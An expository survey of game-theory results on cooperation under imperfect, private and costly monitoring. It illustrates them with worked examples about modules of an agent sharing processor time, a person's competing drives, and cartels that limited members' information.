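Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied a similar problem in the economics of contracts, where members of a group can free-ride on one another's effort. Despite the word "team", the members do not share an objective, because each bears the cost of her own effort. According to Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, the problem arises because pay can depend only on total output, which is all that can be observed, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that output.

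Suppose two members split everything equally, and one of them could add 1 to output through an effort that is as bad for her as losing 0.7. The group would gain 0.3, but she would receive only 0.5 and so lose 0.2. She would make the effort if her share were large enough, but that would leave less for her partner, who faces the same choice. For both to make every worthwhile effort, each would have to receive the full value of what she adds, but the group can't give the same unit of output to both members.

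Holmstrom's solution is to add an outsider, or principal, so that the members' shares need not add up to output. For example, the principal could pay the members all of the output if it reaches a target and keep part of it otherwise. Shared punishments in the running game work similarly, except that there is no outsider and the lost payoff benefits nobody.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) examines a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one chosen at random when output is low. Nobody has to know who shirked, and the spared member can collect what the others lose, so the shares still add up to the team's output. The contract works because the members dislike risk. If they cared only about their average pay, some fixed division of output would give them the same incentives. Among contracts in which the shares add up, this one achieves the best effort levels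 in the widest range of cases. But fear of an arbitrary penalty is an odd basis for cooperation, and it is unclear what in an agent's drives or modules would correspond to it.

### Moods, deadlines and separate meters

Often the only evidence of how a person's parts behaved is an outcome they produced together. A student might have one drive to read more and another to go out. She needs some of both, but too much of either makes her essay late. A missed deadline does not show which drive took too much of her time, so the only available response is one that hurts both, such as a week in which she neither reads nor goes out.

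A mood has more levels than a deadline, but the extra levels don't necessarily help show which drive took too much. Suppose her mood is good, middling or bad with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 if both drives keep to their shares, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 if either takes too much. Pairwise full rank requires at least three signals, and there are three here, but the two defections have identical rows, so the rank is 2. It would still be 2 if she rated her mood from one to a hundred. Different kinds of bad mood would be more useful. If late nights tended to make her irritable and long days of reading tended to make her listless, even a vague sense of which she felt could satisfy pairwise full rank.

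The designer of a machine can often choose the signals. Wolitzky considers *product structure*, in which each player's action affects a separate signal and the noise in these signals is independent. Suppose each module has its own meter, which shows a good reading with probability 0.9 if the module cooperates and 0.8 if it hoards. Although these meters are poor, very patient modules can use them to approach payoffs of 2 each. A joint signal with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 limits such modules to 1.75 each if they do not randomize. For less patient modules, the joint signal may well be better, because weak meters require very large transfers.

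The minimum number of signals does not grow with the number of parts, because the condition compares only two parts at a time. But at a fixed level of patience, adding parts can make cooperation much harder.

### Why "almost always" is weak comfort

With enough distinct signals, the conditions hold for almost every signal structure, meaning that signal probabilities drawn at random would satisfy them with probability one. *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* shows that it is enough to have as many signals as any two players have actions in total, which is four in the running game. The example above shows that three can be enough.

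But an agent's signals do not come from a random draw, so an exact tie that looks like an unlikely coincidence in the mathematics can follow from how the machine works. For example, two modules that share one processor may delay a run in exactly the same way, because the delay depends only on the total processor time they take up.

Near ties are also a problem. Suppose that when one module hoards, the program names the right module with probability 0.26 and the wrong one with probability 0.24. The rows are still independent, so the theorem still applies. But a transfer of t now lowers a defector's expected payoff by only 0.02t, so t must be 50 instead of 3.33. One-for-one transfers can support a target of 1.9 only if δ is at least about 0.996. At δ = 0.99 they support at most 1.75, which shared punishments can already support at δ = 0.59. Wolitzky notes that barely meeting the rank condition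 makes no difference to the folk theorem, because the theorem lets δ be as close to 1 as necessary. A real agent's δ is fixed, so a near tie can limit how much its modules cooperate.

The parts must also know the probabilities. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* objects that equilibria in this literature often depend on players knowing these probabilities precisely, which is unrealistic in most applications. In the near tie, even a small error would do damage, because if the program actually named the wrong module slightly more often than the right one, the transfers would reward hoarding. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, find stronger conditions under which a folk theorem holds even if players are unsure how the signals depend on their actions. Their result also concerns very patient players, so it does not show how well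 parts with ordinary patience could cooperate while still learning what the signals meant.

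## How much information must reach the parts, and how often?

The folk theorems show that some level of patience is enough for cooperation, but that level may be a δ of 0.999 when two modules have a δ of only 0.95. To find out what those modules can sustain, we need results that let patience and signal quality vary together.

### Patience measured against evidence

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that holds at every δ. In any equilibrium, and for any way in which a player might deviate,

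**gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).**

The gain, the detectability and the variance are all averages over the whole course of play.

Detectability measures how strongly a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. To calculate it, we divide the change in each signal's probability by its probability under cooperation, square the result, and average the squares, weighting each by the signal's probability under cooperation. (Statisticians call this average the χ²-divergence.) In the running game, hoarding lowers the probability of an on-time run from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of 44 per cent, and raises that of a late run from 0.1 to 0.5, a change of 400 per cent. The detectability is therefore 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 4², or about 1.78, of which late runs contribute 1.6. If the modules can tell slightly late runs from very late ones, detectability rises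 to about 2.40, using the probabilities given earlier.

The variance matters because false alarms are unavoidable when signals are noisy, so any real threat shows up as variation in payoffs.

The strength of incentives can grow only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the weight of the future relative to the present. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to that weight. Wolitzky explains the difference with a review, in which players pool evidence over many periods before judging it. At δ = 0.99, they can pool roughly 100 periods before discounting makes the outcome of the review too remote to matter. Over 100 periods, the number of bad signals varies by chance by about 10. One defection adds at most one bad signal, so it decides the outcome only about one time in ten.

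We can apply the bound to two modules with separate meters. Cooperation in the running game costs a module 1 and gives the other 3, so the variances of the two payoffs add up to at most 10 (1² + 3²) times the sum of the two modules' frequencies of cooperation. The modules therefore can't cooperate at all if the detectability of hoarding is below (1 − δ)/(10δ). At δ = 0.9 this threshold is about 0.011, so no strategy can sustain cooperation if the meters are right less than about 52.6 per cent of the time. The better meters from the previous section, which show a good reading with probability 0.9 under cooperation and 0.8 under hoarding, have a detectability of 0.11. With these meters, the bound caps the modules' average payoff at about 1.81 for δ = 0.9 and 1.98 for δ = 0.99.

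These are upper limits, and the modules may fall well short of them. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a converse. If public signals record each player's action separately, no signal is too rare, and detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, then a folk theorem holds. But the detectability needed for this result can be much higher than the bound requires. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is worth 1 to each player. An average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability of at least twice 1 − δ, but their construction is sure to work only when detectability reaches about 340 times 1 − δ. The theorems don't settle whether players can achieve that payoff when detectability is between those two levels.

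The upper limit also applies to private monitoring. The proof assumes a neutral mediator who sees all the signals and privately tells each player what to do. If the players can't cooperate then, no other way of distributing the same signals will let them. An engineer whose modules fall below the limit therefore needs better sensors or more patient modules, not just a different routing of the existing messages.

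### A thousand parts

With many parts, the same signals have to cover more actions. In the opening example of *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), a single alarm sounds whenever anyone defects, and nobody defects by accident. Each player's action then determines whether the alarm sounds, so one yes-or-no signal can support cooperation in a group of any size. But if each player sometimes defects by mistake, independently of the others, someone in a large group nearly always defects, and the alarm sounds almost regardless of what any one player does.

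In their general model, each player's action produces an individual outcome with some randomness, and the public signal depends only on these outcomes. They measure the signal by its *channel capacity* C, the most information it can carry about the outcomes in one period. Capacity is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a signal with two possible values carries at most 1 bit. A mood rating from one to a hundred carries at most about 6.6 bits, however many drives contributed to the mood.

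For N players, the average gain from deviating is at most

**κ × (range of payoffs) × √( δC / ((1 − δ)N) ),**

where κ depends only on the noise in the individual outcomes. If (1 − δ)N/C is very large, the players can only do roughly what they would do if they never met again. The intuition is that independent outcomes share no information, so whatever the signal reveals about one player takes up capacity that it could have used for another. On average, each player gets a share of C/N.

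With 1,000 parts and δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)N is 10, so C should not be far below 10. The formula uses natural logarithms, so 10 units are about 14 bits per period, which is on the order of ten bits.

With δ fixed, the theorem shows that twice as many parts need about twice as much information, but it doesn't make ten bits a threshold. Suppose that a part's outcome differs from its intended action 10 per cent of the time. Then κ is about 11.3, and the bound on the average gain is about 3.6 times the payoff range times √C. No gain can exceed the payoff range, so the theorem rules nothing out unless C is below about 0.08, or roughly a tenth of a bit. We therefore can't conclude that a thousand parts with 5 bits must fail, or that 20 bits would be enough.

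Two assumptions further limit when the bound applies. First, it concerns the average temptation, and in some agents only a few parts are tempted. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, one seller can cut quality and many buyers have no reason to deviate, so a signal about the seller alone supports cooperation with any number of buyers. Second, the bound assumes that noise is independent across parts. If parts in groups of K share their noise, the bound holds with KC in place of C, and if all parts share it, the bound no longer depends on the number of parts. Modules in one robot presumably share much of their noise, since a crowded corridor delays all of them.

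### Audit a few or punish everyone

A designer with limited capacity could use *random auditing*, in which each part's outcome has a small, independent chance of becoming public in each period, and nobody learns anything about the other outcomes. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this scheme is nearly the best possible. Under it, a folk theorem holds if (1 − δ)N log N / C is small enough. This condition differs from the one in the impossibility result only by the factor log N.

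In an N-module version of the running game, releasing time still lowers a module's own payoff by 1, and the others now share a benefit of 3, so full cooperation again gives each module 2. A module's outcome is good with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it hoards. If every outcome is public, a bad one must lower the module's future payoffs by 1/0.8, or 1.25 in current payoffs, to deter hoarding, however many modules there are. If 14 bits per period allow about 14 audits among 1,000 modules, each module is audited about once in 70 periods, and a bad outcome found in an audit must lower its future payoffs by about 90. At δ = 0.99, a module's whole cooperative future is worth 198, so two unlucky audits would take away most of it.

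The log N comes from such bad luck. In the proof, each player has an account that accumulates rewards and penalties over a long block of periods. If any account reaches its limit, cooperation breaks down for everyone until the block ends. With more players, it is more likely that at least one account will reach its limit, but the risk for each player falls exponentially as audits become more frequent, so the audit rate has to grow only with log N. For 1,000 modules at δ = 0.99, the audit rate should be well above 7 per cent.

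Shared punishments support cooperation far less effectively. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider equilibria in which all the players' continuation values move together along a line, as they do in a price war. These equilibria can support cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) is roughly exponential in N, even if everyone sees every individual outcome. The best rule of this kind punishes all players when the number of bad outcomes exceeds a limit. If the limit is close to the number expected under cooperation, punishment is frequent and one defection hardly changes its probability. If the limit is much higher, a defection raises that probability by a larger proportion, but punishment is so rare that only an enormous one would deter anyone.

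In the extended running game, the best shared rule punishes everyone when more than about 16 per cent of outcomes are bad, compared with an expected 10 per cent. This table gives the minimum patience needed for such a rule to support any cooperation if the modules don't randomize.

| Number of modules | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999999995 |

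Punishing every module is quite workable when there are ten, but with a thousand, the modules would have to give weight to outcomes two billion periods away. If an agent with very many parts does sustain cooperation among them through the threat of later responses, and the parts make independent errors, those responses almost certainly target particular parts.

### When it helps to learn less often

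When signals are noisy, telling the parts about a defection sooner can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players keep their actions fixed, and a shorter delay before they receive accumulated information. Under perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shortening either the period or the delay can hurt it.

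The two-module running game shows why a delay can help. If the modules learn after each run whether it was on time, shared punishments give them at most 1.75 each. If they instead learn the results of two runs together and punish only when both were late, the chance of punishment is 1 per cent under cooperation and 5 per cent when a module hoards in one of the two runs. Hoarding still makes punishment five times as likely, so the expected punishment needed to deter it is unchanged, but the modules now bear it once every two runs. Their best payoff rises to about 1.87, or to about 1.92 with reports every third run.

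The modules couldn't do this if they saw each result immediately. After an on-time first run, they would know that no punishment could follow this pair of runs, and both would hoard in the second. The delay keeps them from knowing when they are safe, but it also requires far more patience, because the punishment is rarer and must be larger. The necessary δ is 0.59 with a report after every run, about 0.94 after every second run and about 0.993 after every third.

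How often the parts can change their actions also matters, and the effect depends on whether signals bring bad news or good news. Suppose an alarm sounds on average once an hour if both modules cooperate and five times an hour if one hoards. If the modules choose their actions anew every minute, they can still get about 1.74 by punishing after an alarm. Now suppose instead that a bell rings on average five times an hour if both cooperate and once an hour if one hoards. Silence is then the only evidence of hoarding, but most minutes are silent even when both cooperate, so punishing silence would lose the modules far more than they gain by cooperating. If they kept their actions fixed for an hour at a time, a silent hour would be strong evidence of hoarding, and they could get about 1.98. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*,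 describe the same contrast between good and bad news in the earlier paper by Pearce and colleagues.

Their own result applies when information arrives as a continuous, noisy stream without sudden events. Two firms watch a market price that depends on their total output. As the time between their output decisions approaches zero, the best payoff they can get falls to what they would earn without colluding. This holds even if the firms can treat each other unequally or pay each other, and even if the price level makes it obvious whether they are colluding.

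Two weekly tests for cheating produce more false alarms than a single two-week test that combines the evidence and deters cheating equally well. But firms that can act on the first week's price will not wait for the combined test. If the first price was low, each would like the other to cut output and prevent a price war, so each overproduces from the start. As periods shrink from weeks to minutes, each decision rests on less evidence, and false alarms eventually eliminate all the profit. Very long periods also hurt cooperation, because a cheat gains more before anyone responds, so periods of intermediate length work best.

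A cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to enforce a target price. When the price fell, the members blamed one another but couldn't show who was responsible, though one of them was in fact overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. This gave them evidence about individual firms and also pooled it over a month. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

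A high δ between an agent's parts may simply reflect short periods. If an observer divides a person's year into days instead of weeks, each self gives more weight to the next one but also leaves less evidence. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 bound, when noisy news arrives continuously, detectability and 1 − δ shrink in the same proportion as periods get shorter, so their ratio stays constant. If separate signals record what each part does, some cooperation typically survives even as the length of a period approaches zero. If the parts see only one common total, Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result suggests that quick reactions hurt cooperation, and an engineer may do better to let modules revise their behaviour only at intervals.

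### Checks that cost something

So far, players have received signals without using any resources. But a module uses processor time to read another's log, and a person spends an evening going through her bank statements. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) let each player choose, at a cost, to see exactly what the others did in the current period. A player who doesn't look gets only a noisy private signal, and nobody can tell who has looked. The three prove a folk theorem that holds however high the observation cost is.

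Modules can sustain cooperation even when each check greatly reduces their payoff, because they can check rarely. Suppose a check reduces a module's payoff by 5, more than it gains from two periods of full cooperation. Checking every period would make cooperation pointless, but one check in a hundred periods reduces the payoff by only 0.05 per period on average. If modules hoard permanently once a check reveals hoarding, a module that hoards has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a future worth nearly 2 per period. That deters it if δ is at least about 0.98, compared with 1/3 when the modules see everything for free.

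This arithmetic assumes that the modules will carry out the checks. If each is certain that the other cooperated, neither has a reason to spend resources on checking, and if neither checks, both can hoard undetected. So in equilibrium each module must be uncertain about what the other did, and its own best action must depend on what it finds out. Miyagawa and colleagues construct such an equilibrium as follows.

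1. In an ordinary period, each player usually cooperates but occasionally makes a small profitable deviation. A public random draw then determines whether everybody checks. Usually nobody does.
2. After a check, a second draw may start a punishment if it picks a player who deviated. The probability is just high enough to cancel the gain from deviating, which is why players are willing to randomize.
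3. If no punishment starts, a randomly chosen player takes a test. Its next action has to indicate whether a certain other player cooperated, and a player who skipped the check can only guess.
4. Another player, who has a noisy signal of the answer, approves or disapproves through its own next action. Approval brings the tested player slightly better terms in the next long stretch of cooperation, and disapproval slightly worse ones.

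The difference in terms is small, but it can outweigh even a large cost of observation because it lasts until the next check. The proof therefore needs checks to be rare and the players to be patient even relative to the long gaps between checks. A higher cost requires a higher δ, and the theorem doesn't limit how close to 1 that δ may be. The players must also follow a rather intricate code, in which the same action can be a move in the game, an answer or a verdict.

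An engineer can avoid most of this. If a scheduler reads both modules' logs at random times and sends each module the result, neither module needs an incentive to check, and δ only has to be high enough for the chosen frequency of checks. A person has no such scheduler, so this month's self can avoid learning what last month's self spent by leaving the bank statement unopened.

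## What changes when each part sees evidence that the others cannot see?

Suppose each of the two modules has its own sensor to detect whether the other cooperated, instead of a shared signal such as a late run. Each sensor is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other, and neither module sees the other's reading. With ε = 0.05, these sensors are more accurate than most of the signals considered so far, but simple threats of punishment no longer work.

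### Why a bad reading goes unpunished

Wolitzky shows the problem in a two-round game. The modules first play the running game once, then the coordination game described earlier, in which they each get 3 if both choose G, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. The second round represents the rest of their relationship, with G as a good future and B as a punishment.

If the modules saw each other's actions exactly, they could cooperate first, then choose G, with the threat of choosing B if one of them defected. A defector would gain 1 and lose 2. With private sensors, the same plan would have each module choose G after a good reading and B after a bad one.

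1. Module 1 gets a bad reading. Under the plan, module 2 was certain to cooperate, so module 1 concludes that its sensor made an error.
2. Module 2 has its own reading of module 1, which is good with probability 0.95. Module 2 will therefore choose G with probability 0.95, so G is worth 2.85 to module 1 and B only 0.05.
3. Module 1 chooses G whatever it reads. Module 2 can work this out in advance, so it hoards in the first round. The same holds with the modules reversed.

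Even a sensor that errs once in a million readings would not help, because an error that rare is still more likely than a defection that the plan rules out completely. Wolitzky proves that with independent errors, both players defect in the first round of any equilibrium in which each has a single best strategy. Matsushima found a similar result for the infinitely repeated game in 1991. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) write in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that private monitoring has no counterpart to grim trigger, no matter how precise the signals are.

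The modules also lack a shared signal to start punishing, because a private reading is never *common knowledge* (something both know, both know that both know, and so on). A module with a private bad reading cannot tell whether the other expects to be punished. If it starts hoarding anyway, the other will probably take this for a defection. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, notes that such coordination can become more complicated as the private histories grow.

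Simple punishment still works if the private readings nearly always agree. Suppose both modules read the clock at the end of a run, a tenth of runs are late, and each module misreads the clock one time in a hundred. When one module reads "late", the probability that the other did too is about 91 per cent. In the two-round game, B is now worth about 0.91 to that module and G only about 0.28, so it carries out the punishment. Mailath and Morris (2006) study such almost-public histories and show that the parts can always coordinate if their behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent periods. Grim trigger has unlimited memory, so a single misreading could leave one module hoarding forever while the other still believed that nothing had gone wrong.

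Simple threats depend more on the modules making the same mistakes than on their making few mistakes. Two modules that share a mediocre clock may be able to use such threats to cooperate when two modules with excellent separate sensors can't.

### A rule that needs no guess about the other part

The unravelling argument assumes that each module knows what the other did in the first round and has only one best response. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this argument with strategies that switch at random between cooperating and defecting. The switching leaves the other player indifferent between its two actions, so that player is willing to take either, including the one that punishes.

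In the running game, each module is either in the Good state, where it cooperates, or in the Bad state, where it hoards. After a bad reading, a module in the Good state switches to Bad with probability s. After a good reading, a module in the Bad state switches to Good with the same probability. Otherwise it stays in its current state. Let V_G be a module's expected payoff when the *other* module is in the Good state, and V_B its expected payoff when the other is in the Bad state.

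1. Suppose the other module is in the Good state. Hoarding gains 1 now, with weight 1 − δ. It also raises the probability of a bad reading from ε to 1 − ε, which makes a switch more likely by (1 − 2ε)s. The module is indifferent if 1 − δ = δ(1 − 2ε)s(V_G − V_B).
2. If the module cooperates, an error still causes a switch with probability εs. Its payoff is therefore V_G = 2(1 − δ) + δ(V_G − εs(V_G − V_B)). Together with the first equation, this gives **V_G = 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε)**.
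3. The same two steps for a module that faces the Bad state give V_B = ε/(1 − 2ε).
4. Putting both values into the first equation gives **s = (1 − δ)/(2δ(1 − 3ε))**.

With ε = 0.05, modules that start in the Good state get about 1.94 each. The loss of 0.06 is the same as for a public signal with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, and again it does not depend on patience. At δ = 0.9, the switching probability s is about 0.065, so a module responds to roughly one bad reading in fifteen. Since s cannot exceed 1, the rule requires a δ of at least about 0.37, slightly above the 1/3 needed under perfect monitoring.

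Neither module has to estimate which state the other is in, because its own two actions are equally good in either case. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium *belief-free* if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other has privately seen and done, so a module that secretly learned all of the other's readings would still have no reason to change its behaviour.

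Over a very long run, the two-state rule does worse than the figure of 1.94 suggests. While both modules cooperate, each switches to hoarding only about once in 300 periods, but once both are hoarding, they return to cooperation just as slowly. They eventually spend as much time hoarding as cooperating and average only 1 each. At δ = 0.9, periods so far away have little weight in the modules' payoffs, but they might matter to a designer.

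A shorter memory fixes this. Suppose a module always cooperates after a good reading and cooperates with probability 0.59 after a bad one. Cooperating today lowers a module's own payoff by 1 and raises the probability that the other module cooperates tomorrow by 0.37. The other's cooperation is worth 3, so the expected benefit tomorrow is 1.11, which is worth 1 today at δ = 0.9. Both modules are again indifferent between cooperating and defecting and start with a payoff of 1.94, but now they cooperate about 97 per cent of the time in the long run.

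### From accurate sensors to almost any sensors

Ely and Välimäki proved that patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can reach any feasible payoffs above what each can guarantee itself if their private signals are accurate enough, even if the signals are independent. Piccione found a similar result, and both depend on the special structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Ely and colleagues showed that in most other games, belief-free strategies support many payoffs but not all those a folk theorem would cover, even as the noise vanishes.

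Hörner and Olszewski extended the folk theorem to general games in 2006, but they still assumed nearly perfect monitoring. As Sugaya describes their method, they divide the game into blocks of periods. Players are indifferent between their plans at the start of each block but coordinate within it. They can coordinate because a player with a nearly perfect signal can be fairly sure what the other saw.

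When signals are less accurate, players have to combine many of them over long review periods. In Sugaya's example, a player gets a good signal with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.3 if the other player defects. One signal reveals little. But over 365 days, steady cooperation produces about 219 good signals and steady defection about 110, while chance moves either total by only about 10. Matsushima used such reviews to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of any quality.

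Independence matters here because the player under review must not learn how its review is going. If it could tell that the other player had already seen 250 good signals, it would know that it had passed and could defect for the rest of the year. When signals are correlated, it can partly infer what the other has seen from its own readings. Correlation therefore makes reviews harder, although it helps simple punishments.

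After a series of papers on this difficulty, Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for general two-player games. It holds in all but exceptional cases if each player's signal can take enough different values, and the players need neither messages nor a shared random device. In these earlier papers, the players communicated through actions instead of messages, using some periods of cooperation and defection as a code.

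Private information can even let modules do better than public signals alone allow. The modules that saw only whether a run was late could get at most 1.75 each under shared punishments. Sugaya attributes the similar loss in the partnership of Radner and colleagues to the assumption that players respond only to public signals. If players can also use their private knowledge of their own past actions, and can exchange messages, a folk theorem holds even when there are only as many public signals as each player has actions. Two modules that see only "late" or "on time" could then get close to 2 each, as long as each module's hoarding changes the chance of a late run whatever the other does. But they would have to be extremely patient, and their strategies would be far more complicated than hoarding for a while after a late run.

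Private evidence can also be exact but incomplete. Wolitzky describes a population that splits into random pairs each period, so each player sees only what its current partner does. Suppose everyone cooperates until they meet a defector and then defects forever. A single defection spreads almost exponentially and eventually reaches the player who started it. In a population of size N, this threat deters defection as long as (1 − δ) log N is small. For a thousand parts at δ = 0.99, it is about 0.07. A single mistake would spread the same way, but Ellison found a more forgiving version that withstands rare random errors in a population of fixed size. Large populations remain vulnerable if a few members always defect.

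### Letting the parts report what they saw

If the modules can send messages, they can announce their private readings and base punishments on the announcements, which are common knowledge. Compte proved a folk theorem of this kind in 1998, as did Kandori and Matsushima. But a module can misreport its reading, and Sugaya notes that there is no precise evidence of a lie when monitoring is private.

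Suppose that in the running game, a report of hoarding leads both modules to hoard for a while. A module that gets a bad reading then loses by reporting it, so it always reports a good one. If a report of hoarding instead transfers payoff from the reported module to the one reporting it, each module gains by reporting hoarding whatever its reading, so it always does.

Kandori and Matsushima avoid both problems by making each player's future payoff independent of its own report. A third module could report on the other two, and its reports could move payoff between them without affecting its own. This scheme relies on the signals of the remaining players to reveal a deviation by either of any two players and show which of the two deviated, as McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023) explain in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*. With only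 two modules, there is no third to report on them. A report could still lower the accused module's payoff while leaving the accuser's unchanged, but then false alarms reduce the total payoff. With one report per period and ε = 0.05, each module again loses about 0.06.

A module whose payoff does not depend on its report has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. McLean and colleagues therefore require that any deviation with consequences, in actions or in messages, reduce the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They prove a folk theorem under this stricter requirement, with conditions on how the players' joint messages depend on their actions.

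Such incentives require correlated readings. If the errors are independent and everyone is certain to cooperate, a module's reading carries no information about what the others will report, so the same report is best for it whether the reading is good or bad. Bad readings went unpunished earlier for the same reason. An engineer can avoid this problem by having the sensors write directly to a shared log, which turns private monitoring into public monitoring.

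### Why would an indifferent part follow the rule?

Belief-free strategies raise a similar worry about actions. In the one-period rule above, a module cooperates with probability 1 after a good reading and 0.59 after a bad one. It would do equally well if it ignored its readings, but the other module has no reason to cooperate unless the first responds to them.

Small changes in payoffs make this worry more precise. Suppose that in each period a module privately finds hoarding slightly more or less useful than usual. Since it was otherwise indifferent, this small difference should decide what it does. It then ignores yesterday's reading, so the incentive that depended on its response to that reading disappears. Game theorists call a random strategy *purifiable* if players who respond to such small private shocks would approximately reproduce it. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated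 Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) examined strategies of the type Ely and Välimäki used, in which players remember only one period. They found that, even with perfect monitoring, no equilibrium with the same short memory approximates these strategies once the shocks are added. The result doesn't rule out approximations by strategies with unlimited memory, and Wolitzky calls the issue subtle and not fully understood.

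Like other strategies that rely on randomizing, the rule also works only at an exact discount factor. Cooperating gives up 1 today and returns 1.11δ later, so a module is indifferent only at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.91 it would prefer to cooperate and would never punish, while at δ = 0.89 it would always hoard. Cavounidis and colleagues instead require strategies to work at every sufficiently high discount factor. Under that requirement, if private signals are independent, players in the prisoner's dilemma defect in every period.

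Nothing corrects the modules' behaviour if it drifts, either. Suppose learning or a software update makes one module hoard in every period. It still gets 1.94 against a module that follows the two-state rule, so it gains nothing by changing back. The other module now gets about −0.65 (at δ = 0.9), although it would get 0 by hoarding too. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that in a population of players, strategies that defect can take over from any cooperative belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibria with public reports of private signals are more stable, because players strictly prefer the equilibrium actions and are indifferent only about what they report. Heller leaves open whether a new kind of strategy could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players can't communicate.

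Limited memory can prevent cooperation even in equilibria that are not belief-free. In *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, Pęski (2012) shows conditions under which players do in every period only what they might do if they met just once, whatever their discount factor. This happens when signals vary so finely that the beliefs they induce have no gaps, players sort the past into finitely many categories, and small random shocks affect payoffs in every period.

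Suppose a module measures the other's behaviour on a very fine scale but remembers only whether the reading was high or low. Readings just above and just below the cutoff leave it with almost identical beliefs about the other module. Because of the payoff shocks, its probability of cooperating changes only gradually with its beliefs, so it must be almost the same after either reading. But the module treats all high readings alike and all low readings alike, so its behaviour must be the same after every reading. The other module then has nothing to gain by cooperating.

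Pęski's result does not apply to public signals or to sensors with fully independent errors, since the beliefs they induce usually have gaps. Real sensors have only finitely many readings, but an approximate version of the result covers finite signals, with play getting closer to that of a single meeting as signals become finer and memories shorter. Many kinds of part presumably have rich inputs and a small memory, so the result seems a more serious objection to the folk theorems than the need for great patience. It also gives parts a reason to reduce their evidence to a few clearly distinct signals.

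### Predicting by rough categories

Jehiel and Samuelson propose that players cooperate because they predict one another only roughly. A player learns from a record of earlier games between other people. The record lists their actions but not their private signals, so the player groups past situations into a few *analogy classes* and assumes that, in each class, her partner will cooperate as often as people did on average.

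The simplest version divides situations into those in which nobody has defected so far and those in which somebody has. In one example, the record contains two short games. In the first, one player cooperates four times while the other cooperates twice and then defects twice. In the second, both players defect in both periods. Players cooperated in five of the eight choices they made when nobody had yet defected, and in one of the four they made after a defection. The player therefore expects cooperation five-eighths of the time until someone defects and a quarter of the time afterwards.

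This prediction is wrong, because her partner can't see her actions and responds only to noisy signals. But the error solves the original problem. She believes that defecting would make her partner much less likely to cooperate, so she has a reason not to defect. She also believes that her partner is probably cooperating, so one bad signal doesn't make her defect. She starts to defect only when bad signals have made an earlier defection sufficiently likely. Some of the results don't require accurate signals.

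The difference between the two categories has to be large. In the running game at δ = 0.9, frequencies of five-eighths and a quarter would not stop a player from hoarding, but 95 and 5 per cent would be enough to make her start by cooperating. The account also depends on players not discovering their mistake. If the record included the private signals, players could learn that their partners respond to readings rather than actions, and part of the incentive might disappear. Still, the account requires less of the parts than the folk theorems do, because a module that learned from past runs would more plausibly arrive at "hoarding usually leads to trouble" than at a switching probability of 0.065.

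### When seeing less helps

Kandori proved that more precise public signals can't hurt cooperation, at least if players respond only to those signals. The players can always agree to act on a blurred version of a precise signal. This argument fails for private signals, because nobody can force a player to ignore what it knows.

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other's sales. Members of a cartel for isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its own sales. Everyone saw only the total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not the others'. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain this in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* by separating three effects of information. It makes cheating easier to detect and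 helps the cartel adjust its prices to the market, but it also helps each member choose the best moment to cheat.

The third effect dominates when firms divide the market, each selling at home and staying out of the others' territories. A firm notices immediately if a rival enters its home market, so it needs no further data to detect cheating, and it doesn't need to know about demand abroad to set its prices at home. It would mainly use data on its rivals' recent prices and sales to work out which foreign market was worth entering. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions, firms with more precise information about each other need more patience to keep to the agreement.

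A variant of the running game shows the same effect. Suppose the gain from hoarding is 0.5 in half of all periods and 1.5 in the other half, depending on how busy the other module is. Each module always detects the other's hoarding afterwards. If a module can't tell which kind of period it is in, it compares an average gain of 1 with the loss of future cooperation, and grim trigger works for any δ of at least 1/3. If it can see the other's workload, the loss of future cooperation has to outweigh a gain of 1.5, which requires a δ of at least about 0.43. An engineer could therefore make cooperation easier by letting each module see when the other has hoarded processor time but not how busy the other currently is.

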